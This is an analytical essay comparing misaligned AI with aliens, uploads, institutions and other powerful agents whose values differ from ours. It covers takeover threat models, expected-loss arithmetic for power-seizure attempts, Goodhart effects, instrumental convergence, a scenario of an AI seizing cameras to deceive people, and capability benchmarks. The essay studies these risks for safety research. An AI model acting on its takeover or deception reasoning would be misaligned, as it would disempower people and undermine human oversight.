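# Misaligned AI compared with other powerful agents that do not share human values

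## The question and the three things that decide the answer

Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. AI safety researchers worry that such a system, once capable enough, could take power from humanity and shape the future in ways people would not want. Other agents could do this too. Aliens might arrive with values of their own. Genetically enhanced people and uploaded humans (human minds run as software from detailed brain scans) might come to hold different values from everyone else. Corporations and states can act in ways their members would not choose, dictators seize countries, and each generation hands the world to another that may believe different things. If the danger lies simply in being weaker than something with different values, all of these should cause alarm, and the special attention AI gets needs explaining.

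In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) doubted that a utilitarian has any clear reason to prefer a human future to one run by misaligned AI. Rohin Shah, a research scientist who works on AI safety at DeepMind, objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that he shares far more background with future humans than with such an AI, so he expects their values to stay closer to his (*All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*). Barnett replied with three other changes that would bring in beings less like us than our descendants: genetically engineering humans, uploading humans onto computers, and a conscious alien species of human-level ability immigrating to Earth through a portal. He found it far from obvious that any of these would make the world worse by an impartial standard.

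In his reply, Shah said that genetic engineering and uploading seemed broadly fine to him, because he still expected a high correlation between values. The aliens worried him more than human-level misaligned AI would, mostly because humans would have less control over them, but less than misaligned AI in general, because they are not superintelligent. He said he had barely thought about these scenarios and could easily change his mind, but he would be surprised if the values in any of them could differ from his about as much as a misaligned AI's could.

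An offhand comment is weak evidence for the ranking itself, but this one is useful because Shah gives a different reason for each step.

### Capability, human control and value correlation

Capability is how well an agent, with all its copies, members and tools, can bring about what it wants against resistance. Capability is why Shah ranks misaligned AI in general above the aliens, since "in general" includes superintelligence, an agent far more able than the best humans at nearly all mental work. "Human-level" describes a single individual about as able as a skilled human at most mental work, regardless of how many such individuals there are. Barnett's portal lets in a whole species, and a human-level AI might run in a million copies at once, so two agents can both be human-level and still differ enormously in capability.

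Human control covers the means humans have to shape, watch, correct, restrain or stop an agent. Barnett's example makes the aliens and human-level misaligned AI roughly equal in ability, but humans have more control over the AI. Developers choose how to train it, can test it before release, and can switch it off as long as it is too weak to prevent them. Nobody on Earth helped raise the aliens. Control can also make up for a good deal of difference in values. In the same exchange, Barnett pointed out that employees do not share their employers' exact preferences, or they would hardly need a significant wage, yet most are docile and fit into the culture around them. He expected misaligned AI to look much like that by default. Whether or not he is right about AI, employees are a fair example of agents with imperfectly matched values whom others can live with, partly because contracts, laws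 and the possibility of dismissal constrain them.

Value correlation is how closely an agent's values and human values agree in ranking outcomes. It runs from 1 (the same ranking) through 0 (unrelated) to -1 (opposed). Shah is at ease about enhanced and uploaded humans only because he expects them to want broadly what he wants. They could be much more capable than anyone alive now, and perhaps harder to control. An agent with a correlation near zero may be indifferent rather than hostile, but if it is capable, it may still leave very little of what people care about.

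Shah and Barnett used different standards. Shah spoke of correlation with "my values". Barnett distinguished the values that existing humans happen to hold from a cosmopolitan utilitarian ethics, and argued that a change could eliminate much of what existing humans value without being bad by that ethics. The comparisons that follow use human values as the standard, though humans disagree with one another and a committed utilitarian may score some of these agents quite differently.

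Because Shah's reasons come one at a time, his ranking gives little help with mixed cases. It is silent on an uploaded human with the abilities of a superintelligence, where high value correlation would have to be weighed against extreme capability and weak control. A contributor to LessWrong, another forum with a long history of debate on AI risk, came at the puzzle from this other side in 2022. The contributor suspected that the biggest problem was the superhuman power of an AI and not its unaligned goals, and asked whether it would really matter if a machine gained such power or if a human, a government or a business did. Readers were to imagine themselves uploaded and able to improve their own minds without limit. Would their goals converge on damaging humanity, and if not, what would make the difference? Here capability is fixed at the maximum and values are the thing in doubt. (Institutions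 fit the thought experiment badly, because they tend to be weak when they act against the shared interests of the people they depend on.)

### How likely a takeover is, and how bad it would be

"Worrying" in Shah's comment covers both how likely an agent is to take over and how bad the future would be if it did. A takeover here means gaining decisive power over humanity that others cannot reverse.

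Written arguments about AI risk often treat these separately. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has six premises. The first three concern whether people will be able to build powerful, goal-directed AI, whether they will have strong incentives to do so, and whether aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The other three are that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, that this will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity, and that such disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. From rough credences for all six, Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, which he revised upward in May 2022. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*,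 a review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, also divides the argument into steps: AI systems might seek power, they might obtain it, and this could lead to catastrophe.

One can accept that AI will disempower humanity and still deny that the result must be a catastrophe. Barnett is close to that position. He complains that writers conflate existential risk with the replacement of humans by another form of life. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would leave an empty planet, but misaligned AI would probably go on to build a civilization. We would have to judge the value of that civilization separately from the probability of a takeover.

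The argument also has an earlier gap, between an agent gaining power and humans losing it. The philosopher Adam Bales examines this gap for AI in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), and his distinctions also apply to the other agents. He separates "power over" from "power to". One person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Power over need not be sinister, and Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. He calls illegitimate power over others domination, which always has a loser because someone must be dominated. Power to can grow without anyone losing. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more as a result, and the patients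 can do more too.

The distinction between power to do things and power over others matters because the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power concerns the first kind. Money, computers and factories help with almost any goal, so agents with many different goals will want them as a means to those goals (as "instrumental goals"). This does not by itself show that humans will be dominated. Bales finds two ways to repair the argument. An agent might want power over humans to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Or it might take the land, energy and materials that people need without ever giving a human an order, and humans would lose their own power to live well as a side effect.

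Bales also distinguishes domination from two other losses humans could suffer. Incapacitation means that people can no longer secure food and shelter or build meaningful lives, and disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilization. Disenfranchisement can happen without incapacitation. In one of his scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization across it. Someone who cares mainly about the welfare of people on Earth might consider this a small loss, but it would be an enormous one to someone who hoped that human values would shape the galaxy. Bales mostly sets aside how bad each outcome would be, though he remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of society is a different case from the loss of democratic control.

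### Multiplying the parts

A rough way to put likelihood and badness together is to multiply:

expected loss = chance it tries × chance it succeeds × share of value lost

The middle term is the chance that the agent succeeds if it tries, and the last is the share of value lost if it does. The share is measured against the future humanity would otherwise have had, so 1 means that everything of value is gone. It could exceed 1 if the outcome were worse than a future with no value, or fall below 0 if the agent's future were better than ours.

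The figures below are invented and only show how the terms interact. They describe a weak agent that often tries to seize power but almost always fails, and a strong agent that seldom tries but would often succeed.

| Agent (invented numbers) | Chance it tries | Chance it succeeds | Share of value lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00025 |
| Strong agent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.027 |
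| Weak agent after a gain in capability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The strong agent's expected loss is 108 times the weak agent's, even though it is five times less likely to try. Almost all of the difference comes from its chance of success, which is 300 times higher, while the share of value lost is less than twice as high. With numbers like these, whether the weak agent's values are somewhat better or worse than they look hardly affects the ranking, but giving it a new weapon or a powerful AI would greatly change the comparison, as the last row shows. About a hundred weak agents, each acting independently, would together pose roughly the same expected loss as one strong agent, so a comparison between kinds of agent has to account for how many of each there are.

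Shah's three variables do not match the three terms one to one. Capability and human control mostly set the chance of success, and value correlation mostly sets the share of value lost. The chance of trying depends on all three variables and also on whether the agent is averse to seizing power, which it can be even if its values are quite unlike ours. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues this for AI by analogy to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no human would make. An AI with many strange drives might similarly turn down the option of taking control, but the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this in systems smarter than humans.

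The product also leaves out failed attempts, which can kill a great many people. It doesn't count cases where humans might lose control without anyone trying to take it, for instance if AI made the world too complex for them to understand or steer.

The terms are also not independent, because an agent with any foresight will consider its chances of success before it acts. Bales observes that an AI that used force would face retaliation, that humans would bring whatever AI they still controlled to the fight, and that they might find allies among other powerful systems if there were several. Trade may then be the better way to get human labour and to keep humans from becoming a threat. This restraint weakens as the agent grows stronger, so it may become more likely to try as it becomes more likely to succeed. An agent's good behaviour while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will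 behave once it is strong.

The dependence can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nobody knows how capable the strong agent is, and that it is equally likely to be feeble or formidable. If it is feeble, it has a 0.02 chance of trying to take over and a 0.01 chance of succeeding if it tries. If it is formidable, the chances are 0.18 and 0.59. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.3, as in the table, and multiplying them gives a 0.03 chance of a successful takeover. But the actual chance is half of (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.59), or about 0.053. With the same 0.9 share of value lost, the expected loss rises from 0.027 to about 0.048. Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer because the middle term should be the chance of success given that the agent tries. An agent that tries is probably the formidable one, so that chance is about 0.53.

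In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung effectively assigns a probability of 1 to humanity being disempowered by 2100 if an AI is capable of disempowering it and tries to do so by then. This is reasonable if "capable" means able to overcome whatever resistance humans would put up, but the uncertainty is then about whether any AI will be that capable.

However, greater capability can make some harms more likely and others less likely. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI is strong enough to control humans but still has something to gain from their labour or to fear from their opposition. An AI above this zone has little reason to control them. He is unsure that the zone exists, since any system able to control humans might already no longer need them. An AI above the zone could still ruin people by taking the resources they live on. Whether it would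 do so depends heavily on the scope of its goals. A system that wants to give sound advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for vast resources, while one that wants as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more.

The scope of an agent's goals therefore affects both how likely it is to try to take over and what share of value is lost if it succeeds. Estimates of that share should condition on takeover, using the values an agent would likely have given that it seized power rather than the average values of its kind. An AI with modest goals might be able to take over but have no reason to. AIs that do take over will more often have goals that are hard to satisfy, and such goals leave less for everyone else.

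## What happens when a powerful agent's goals are unrelated to ours

A capable agent can ruin the future just by being indifferent to what humans value. The reasoning applies to any agent that is good at getting what it wants, although most of the people who worked out the mathematics were thinking about AI.

### Picking the best of a million outcomes

Suppose an agent can bring about any one of N possible outcomes and picks the one it likes best. Call an outcome's value to the agent U and its value to humans V. Measure both in standard deviations from their average over all possible outcomes, and suppose that both follow the bell curve, with correlation r. An outcome that scores U for the agent then scores r × U for humans on average, so

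expected V of the chosen outcome = r × expected maximum of N draws from the bell curve

Humans choosing the best of a million outcomes for themselves would expect to get about 4.86. An agent whose values have a correlation of 0.9 with theirs would get them 4.4 on average, and one with a correlation of 0.5 would get them 2.4. An agent whose values are unrelated to theirs would get them 0, the average over all possible outcomes.

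| Correlation r | 100 outcomes | 1 million outcomes | 1 billion outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| -0.5 | -1.3 | -2.4 | -3.0 |

The number of outcomes represents capability, since a more capable agent has more outcomes to choose from. Humans do better as the agent grows more capable if there is any positive correlation between its goals and theirs, but its capability makes no difference to them if the correlation is zero.

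A score of 0 would be a disaster, because today's world is far better for us than the average possible arrangement of matter. Almost every random arrangement of the Earth's atoms would have no breathable air and no people. Suppose today's world sits 3 standard deviations above the average (an invented figure). If an agent with unrelated goals chose among a million options, humanity would be expected to lose all 3. Even a correlation of 0.5 between its goals and ours would be expected to leave people at 2.4, worse off than they are now. The correlation would have to be about 0.62 for them to break even.

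Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call this drop the "primordial-contemporary gap" in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Contemporary value is the best an agent could do while knowing nothing about the world or about what people want. Primordial value is the best it could do by expertly pursuing a goal that contains no information about either. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network is harmless because it is incompetent. It falls over and lies there, and the world stays as it was. A superintelligent robot that wanted to maximize the output of a random network applied to its camera images would rearrange whatever the cameras could see, probably into something nobody would recognize.

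They also prove a lower limit on how much information about human preferences a goal must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. The limit is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome. This second factor appears because any one good outcome may prove impossible, so the designer needs to describe a long list of alternatives.

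How demanding the requirement is depends on the inputs. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a primordial value of about 0.001 and a one-in-a-million chance that any given outcome is attainable, the limit comes to about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, less than the text of a long novel. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, perhaps terabytes to describe one outcome for a coding agent, and millions or billions of outcomes to describe. Their theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values are more regular than that, and someone who learns that people dislike one famine can guess that they will dislike the next. A second theorem allows an agent to generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous. They leave more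 realistic kinds of generalization to later work, so the theorems explain how the loss could happen better than they measure how likely it is.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weak enough agent can improve on today's world even if its goal contains very little information. The proof shows that a suitable goal and level of capability exist, but a designer would still have to find them.

### When the extremes behave differently

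The simple selection model is favorable to agents whose values correlate fairly highly with human values, because it assumes that U and V are related in the same way for extreme outcomes as for ordinary ones. This assumption may not hold if the difference between the agent's values and human values has a heavy tail, meaning that very large differences are rare but much more common than a bell curve predicts.

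Height has a light-tailed distribution, so if two strangers are together more than four metres tall, both are probably tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if they are together worth ten billion dollars, one is probably a billionaire and the other has an ordinary bank balance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to an agent that scores each outcome by its human value plus an error. The paper considers only outcomes that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold. If the error has a light tail and human value has no upper limit, the expected human value of these outcomes rises without limit too. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, their expected human value falls back to the average, because the high scores come from large errors, and the agent does no better for humans than it would by choosing at random.

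Goodhart's law is the problem that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak version of it when errors follow the bell curve. When errors have heavy tails, a measure that has a correlation of 0.9 with the true goal can become counterproductive if it is used to select more narrowly than roughly the top half of candidates. A superintelligence choosing one outcome in a million would be far more selective.

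The heavy-tail theorem assumes that human value has a much lighter tail than the error, which may be false if a few possible futures are astronomically good for people. It also assumes that the error is independent of human value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that without this independence, when the size of the error depends on the true goal, a lighter tail can make the true goal fall faster. Kwa and colleagues also sampled scores from a few open-source reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, and found mostly light tails. They warn that future sources of reward could be different.

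### Goals that leave something out

Few agents would have goals completely unrelated to ours. A corporation needs living customers, and an AI trained on human feedback will probably want some of what its trainers wanted. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies goals that include some of the things people value and omit the rest. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one attribute means less of another. A human gives a robot a goal that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues that goal as far as it can.

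They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something in its goal and get a higher score, so the world would not have settled. The robot lowers the omitted attributes only to free resources for its goal, not out of hostility to them.

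Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push human welfare to or below any given level, however low. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when people care less about each extra unit of something they already have plenty of. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Without the first condition, it is possible to construct an incomplete goal that the robot could pursue to the limit while welfare kept returning to a tolerable level.

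Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The system might start with 2 each of revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 17.6 (the starting values are invented). If the designers tell it to maximize only revenue and engagement, it shifts resources towards those two. The total first climbs to 20, and the system would seem to be working well. But it keeps going until diversity and well-being reach 0 and the total has dropped to 14.1. The loss ends there because none of the four attributes can fall below 0. The unlimited loss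 in the theorem requires attributes that can get much worse than that.

If the four attributes varied independently and by equal amounts, the system's goal would have a correlation of about 0.71 with total welfare. In the selection model, with a million outcomes, humans would then get 3.4, which is a good result. But once resources run short, the attributes no longer vary independently, because increasing revenue takes resources from the things that the goal omits. A goal can therefore agree well with human values across all imaginable states and still conflict with them among the states a powerful agent would choose between.

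The model assumes that everything people value uses up some shared resource. If something uses none of the resources the agent needs, or helps the agent, the agent has no reason to reduce it. A corporation that depends on healthy workers has some reason to protect their health, even if it doesn't value their health in itself.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three remedies work within the model. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in its goal is also a gain for people. This is hard in practice because nobody can list everything the robot must leave alone. The human can also replace the goal at regular intervals. If the robot might waste any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if it wastes nothing, the human can keep setting its goal to the attributes that matter most at the moment, and welfare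 will rise as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the human steps in. Welfare eventually stops rising short of the best state, but it can reach that state if the human combines regular updates with protection for omitted attributes.

Replacing the goal, with or without this protection, requires human control, so it is no help against an agent that has already taken over.

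### Resources that help with almost any goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume competition for resources in their model. In practice, whether agents with arbitrary goals would compete with humans depends on what those goals require. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. In principle, both could get what they want, since everything could be a red cube. But if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take it from the other.

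This overlap in instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence. Nick Bostrom, whom Thorstad quotes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, states it as the claim that attaining certain means would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals. Thorstad challenges the use of this claim in arguments about AI risk. The claim is fairly weak, because a thing can be useful without being worth the effort or risk of getting it. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that if an agent's desires are picked at random, rationality still favours some choices over others, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's existing desires.

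*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) looks for such conflicts in simulations of two agents moving around a grid. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI. Each agent's goal is a set of random rewards between 0 and 1, one for every combination of the two agents' positions. Agent H first learns the best way to pursue its goal while Agent A moves at random. Agent H's behaviour is then fixed, and Agent A learns to pursue its own goal in response. This represents an AI that learns much faster than people can adapt.

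They repeat this for many pairs of goals and calculate the average future reward each agent can expect from each position, which they call POWER. A position with high POWER is a good place to be whatever the agent's goal. The centre of the grid is one example, because everywhere else is close to it. Finally, they compare the two agents' POWER across all positions. A positive correlation means that the same positions tend to suit both agents, and a negative one means that positions that suit one agent tend to be bad for the other.

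In the first experiment with two agents, on a 3 × 3 grid, the experimenters varied how closely the agents' goals agreed. For a goal correlation of 0.3, for example, the agents received identical goals in 30% of the draws and independent goals in the rest. With identical goals, their POWER also had a correlation of 1, and Agent H even preferred that Agent A, rather than itself, occupy the central square. With independent goals, the correlation of their POWER fell to about -0.5. Although the agents' goals were not opposed, Agent H tended to be worse off when Agent A had more options. The goal correlation had to reach about 0.2 before this conflict disappeared on average, though that figure depends on how the experimenters mixed the goals.

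Harris and simonsdsuo then moved the agents to a maze of 31 squares and kept their goals independent throughout. They varied how much weight the agents gave to future rewards and whether both agents could stand on the same square.

| Agents in the maze | Correlation of POWER when they can share a square | Correlation of POWER when they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | -0.54 | -0.45 |
| Far-sighted | -0.32 | -0.45 |

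Keeping the agents apart reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost options when they stood next to each other. Far-sighted agents came into greater conflict, because Agent A's best positions were those from which it could trap Agent H in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as the experimenters made the agents more far-sighted.

The result is partly due to the design. Every reward depends on where both agents are, so each agent is affected by the other's movements even when they can pass through each other. If each cared only about its own position and neither could block the other, Agent A's position would make no difference to Agent H. Agent H also cannot adapt, bargain or put up a fence once Agent A starts learning. The experiments therefore show that independent goals can produce conflict in a shared world, but not how strong the conflict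 would be if people could respond. They also measure which positions are useful to an agent, which does not show that it would try to seize everything.

### Whether takeover is worth the cost

Grace uses this gap as an objection. Grace wants some good romance, and controlling the universe might help, but it would take so many resources and so much effort that trying it for this goal, or nearly any other human goal, would be absurd. Takeover might be easier for an AI than for a person, but it would have to be so much easier that it went from absurd to obviously the best plan. Grace imagines superintelligent systems that try to increase Amazon's market share more or less legally. People end up buying far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone never looks like a good way to increase sales.

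A little arithmetic helps to test this. Let 1 be how well the agent would do by its own standards after a successful takeover, and let w be how well it does by working peacefully. Suppose a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. If p is its chance of success, and the attempt itself costs c, then trying pays when

p - c > w

Someone who already gets 90% of the romance that a ruler of the universe could hope for would need a better than 90% chance of success for seizing power to be worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside. Grace is right about goals like this. But an agent that values resources in strict proportion to their amount, and owns a billionth of what it could seize, has almost nothing to lose. A one-in-a-million chance would be well worth taking if it risked little more than what it already owned. Grace's objection fails for this agent, and no amount of ordinary success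 would satisfy it, because it could seize so much more than it could earn.

An agent's capability also affects whether it has reason to seize control. If it can get 90% of what it wants peacefully, a 50% chance of success gives it no reason to try, but a 99% chance does if the attempt takes few resources. A very capable agent might also get better terms from peaceful trade, which would weaken its reason to seize control. Human restraint is poor evidence of how such an agent would act, because nearly everyone's chance of seizing control is close to zero.

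The inequality also assumes an agent that consistently weighs every option, and Grace doubts that useful AI systems must be like this. A system might act like someone who tries to make a company profitable without searching for every possible way to do it. Others may have only near-term goals, and so little use for vast resources. Near-term goals offer less protection if the agent is fast, because an agent that can take over within a year could do so to achieve a goal two years away. Grace's objection therefore refutes the claim that almost any goal would lead a capable agent to attempt takeover, but agents with open-ended goals are still dangerous, as are agents so strong that they could take over with very little effort.

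### Small differences everywhere and large differences in a few places

Grace also doubts that an agent's values must match human values exactly for the future to go well. People's values differ even after long reflection, and few people consider a future shaped by someone else's values a catastrophe. An AI whose values fell within the range of human disagreement would be no worse. Grace compares learning values to learning faces. A face with no nose would look very wrong, but AI systems trained on photographs hardly ever leave it out.

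Defenders of the argument for AI risk can agree with this if the differences are small everywhere. Suppose the agent's score for an outcome never differs from the human score by more than some small amount e. The agent then stays safe however capable it becomes, because the outcome it likes best is at most 2e worse for humans than the best one available. At worst, it overrates its favourite by e and underrates the humans' favourite by e.

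Other agents might agree with humans almost perfectly in ordinary cases but disagree wildly in a few strange ones. For example, an AI might learn what people want from their approval of what they see through a set of cameras. What looks good on camera is nearly always good, but the AI's values could also give a high score to taking over the cameras and showing people a pleasant picture while things go badly. This situation might never come up in training, and a weak system could not bring it about, but a strong system that searched for the highest-scoring outcome might well find it.

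The comparison with faces is less reassuring once we distinguish imitation from search. Producing a typical face only requires imitating examples, but when a computer searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, the result usually does not look like a face. A superhuman agent has to search in this way when it does things nobody has done before, because it has no examples to imitate.

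These two kinds of difference can produce the same correlation with human values. In the example of the million outcomes, suppose one agent scores each outcome 0.385 too high or too low, at random. A second agent agrees exactly with humans except on one outcome in 100,000, to which it adds a bonus of between 20 and 200, regardless of what the outcome is worth to people. Both agents have a correlation of about 0.93 with human values. The first agent's choice is never more than 0.77 worse than the best available outcome, which has an expected value of 4.86. The second finds about ten outcomes with a bonus and chooses the one with the largest, so the expected value to humans is close to 0, nearly as bad as with an agent whose values are unrelated to theirs.

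Ordinary testing would probably rank these two agents in the wrong order. The first agent's errors would appear immediately, but if people checked the second agent on 1,000 randomly chosen outcomes, they would have a 99% chance of finding no disagreement. Differences between people look more like the first agent's errors, at least in cases such as the cameras, since almost everyone would object to the deception if they knew about it. But no human has ever had as wide a range of outcomes to choose from as a superintelligence would, so human agreement is also largely untested outside familiar situations.

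## Misaligned advanced AI

Researchers have measured AI's capabilities more closely than those of aliens, dictators or any of the other agents. They have mostly measured commercial systems that do roughly what their users want. The results indicate how much a misaligned AI built in the same way could do, but not whether it would try to take over.

### What current systems can do

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time a person needs. The AI's "time horizon" is the task length at which this chance falls to 50%, so an AI with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that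 would take a person two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

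The figures are less reliable for the most capable models, because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR's confidence interval for it runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to press coverage cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months.

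AI progress is less impressive on tasks whose answers no program can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that AI progress has recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics.

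OpenAI has published figures for the research tasks that its own staff give to AI agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the share that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By rough interpolation, the October agents had a 50% horizon of two or three hours on this work, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at an 80% success rate. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals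 who are new to each project, and someone who already knew the code would often finish much sooner. The companies' figures could also mislead, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and may assign harder ones as the agents improve.

Neither kind of task looks much like a takeover. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that METR itself acknowledges that its tasks involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. Anyone trying to seize power would face opponents, and a single mistake could expose the attempt. A horizon ten times longer also does not make an AI ten times as capable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps.

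Simulated network attacks come somewhat closer, because the AI has to string many steps together on an unfamiliar system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The institute's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared several models given the same computing budget. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single attempt completed 22. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. However, the simulated network has no defenders who notice an intrusion and respond.

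Capability may also rise faster because AI systems help to build their successors. After investigating Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, so outsiders mostly have to trust METR's judgement.

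Another METR experiment had more modest results. Volunteers had already made the training of a small language model about 33 times faster, and six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run trying to speed it up further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. By METR's very uncertain estimate, each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 when people do the work, so they might have achieved about 4% with the full budget. The models tested were weaker than the unreleased ones at Anthropic, which may partly explain the gap between the two findings.

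### Copies, speed and shared knowledge

A human-level AI differs from a person in that its owner can copy it. Training a doctor takes many years and produces one doctor. Training an AI is expensive too, but the owner can then run as many copies as the available chips allow. The owner can also build what one copy learns into the next version of all of them, while people have to teach each new generation from the beginning.

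Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI, each working five times as fast as a person, for 168 hours a week instead of 40. They would do as many hours of work as 210,000 people. These numbers are invented, and the total overstates what the copies could achieve, because some work is hard to divide. METR notes that an AI that solves a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems has done a one-hour task a thousand times, which is much easier than a thousand-hour task. Copies also cost money. OpenAI estimated that its median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, and one at the 90th percentile spent $23,000, according to TechRadar. A misaligned AI that wanted a huge number of copies would have to obtain the chips to run them.

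Having many copies also changes how much reliability matters. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's 50% standard does not address reliability at all. The objection is serious if a plan has many steps that must all succeed. An AI with an even chance at each of ten steps would complete the plan about once in 1,000 attempts. But if only one of ten attempts at a single step has to succeed, the same AI has a 99.9% chance of success.

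Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to fail at the same tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, where running more copies would not help. Repeated attempts also help only if failure goes unnoticed or has no serious consequences. An AI can try a thousand times to find a flaw in software on its own computer, but the first failed attempt at a takeover might get every copy switched off.

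Grace questions whether individual intelligence is the source of human power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from other continents. The ordinary person benefits from thousands of years of other people's discoveries, and from the banks, communications and markets that let strangers cooperate. A human-level AI without any of this would have little more power than the Stone Age genius.

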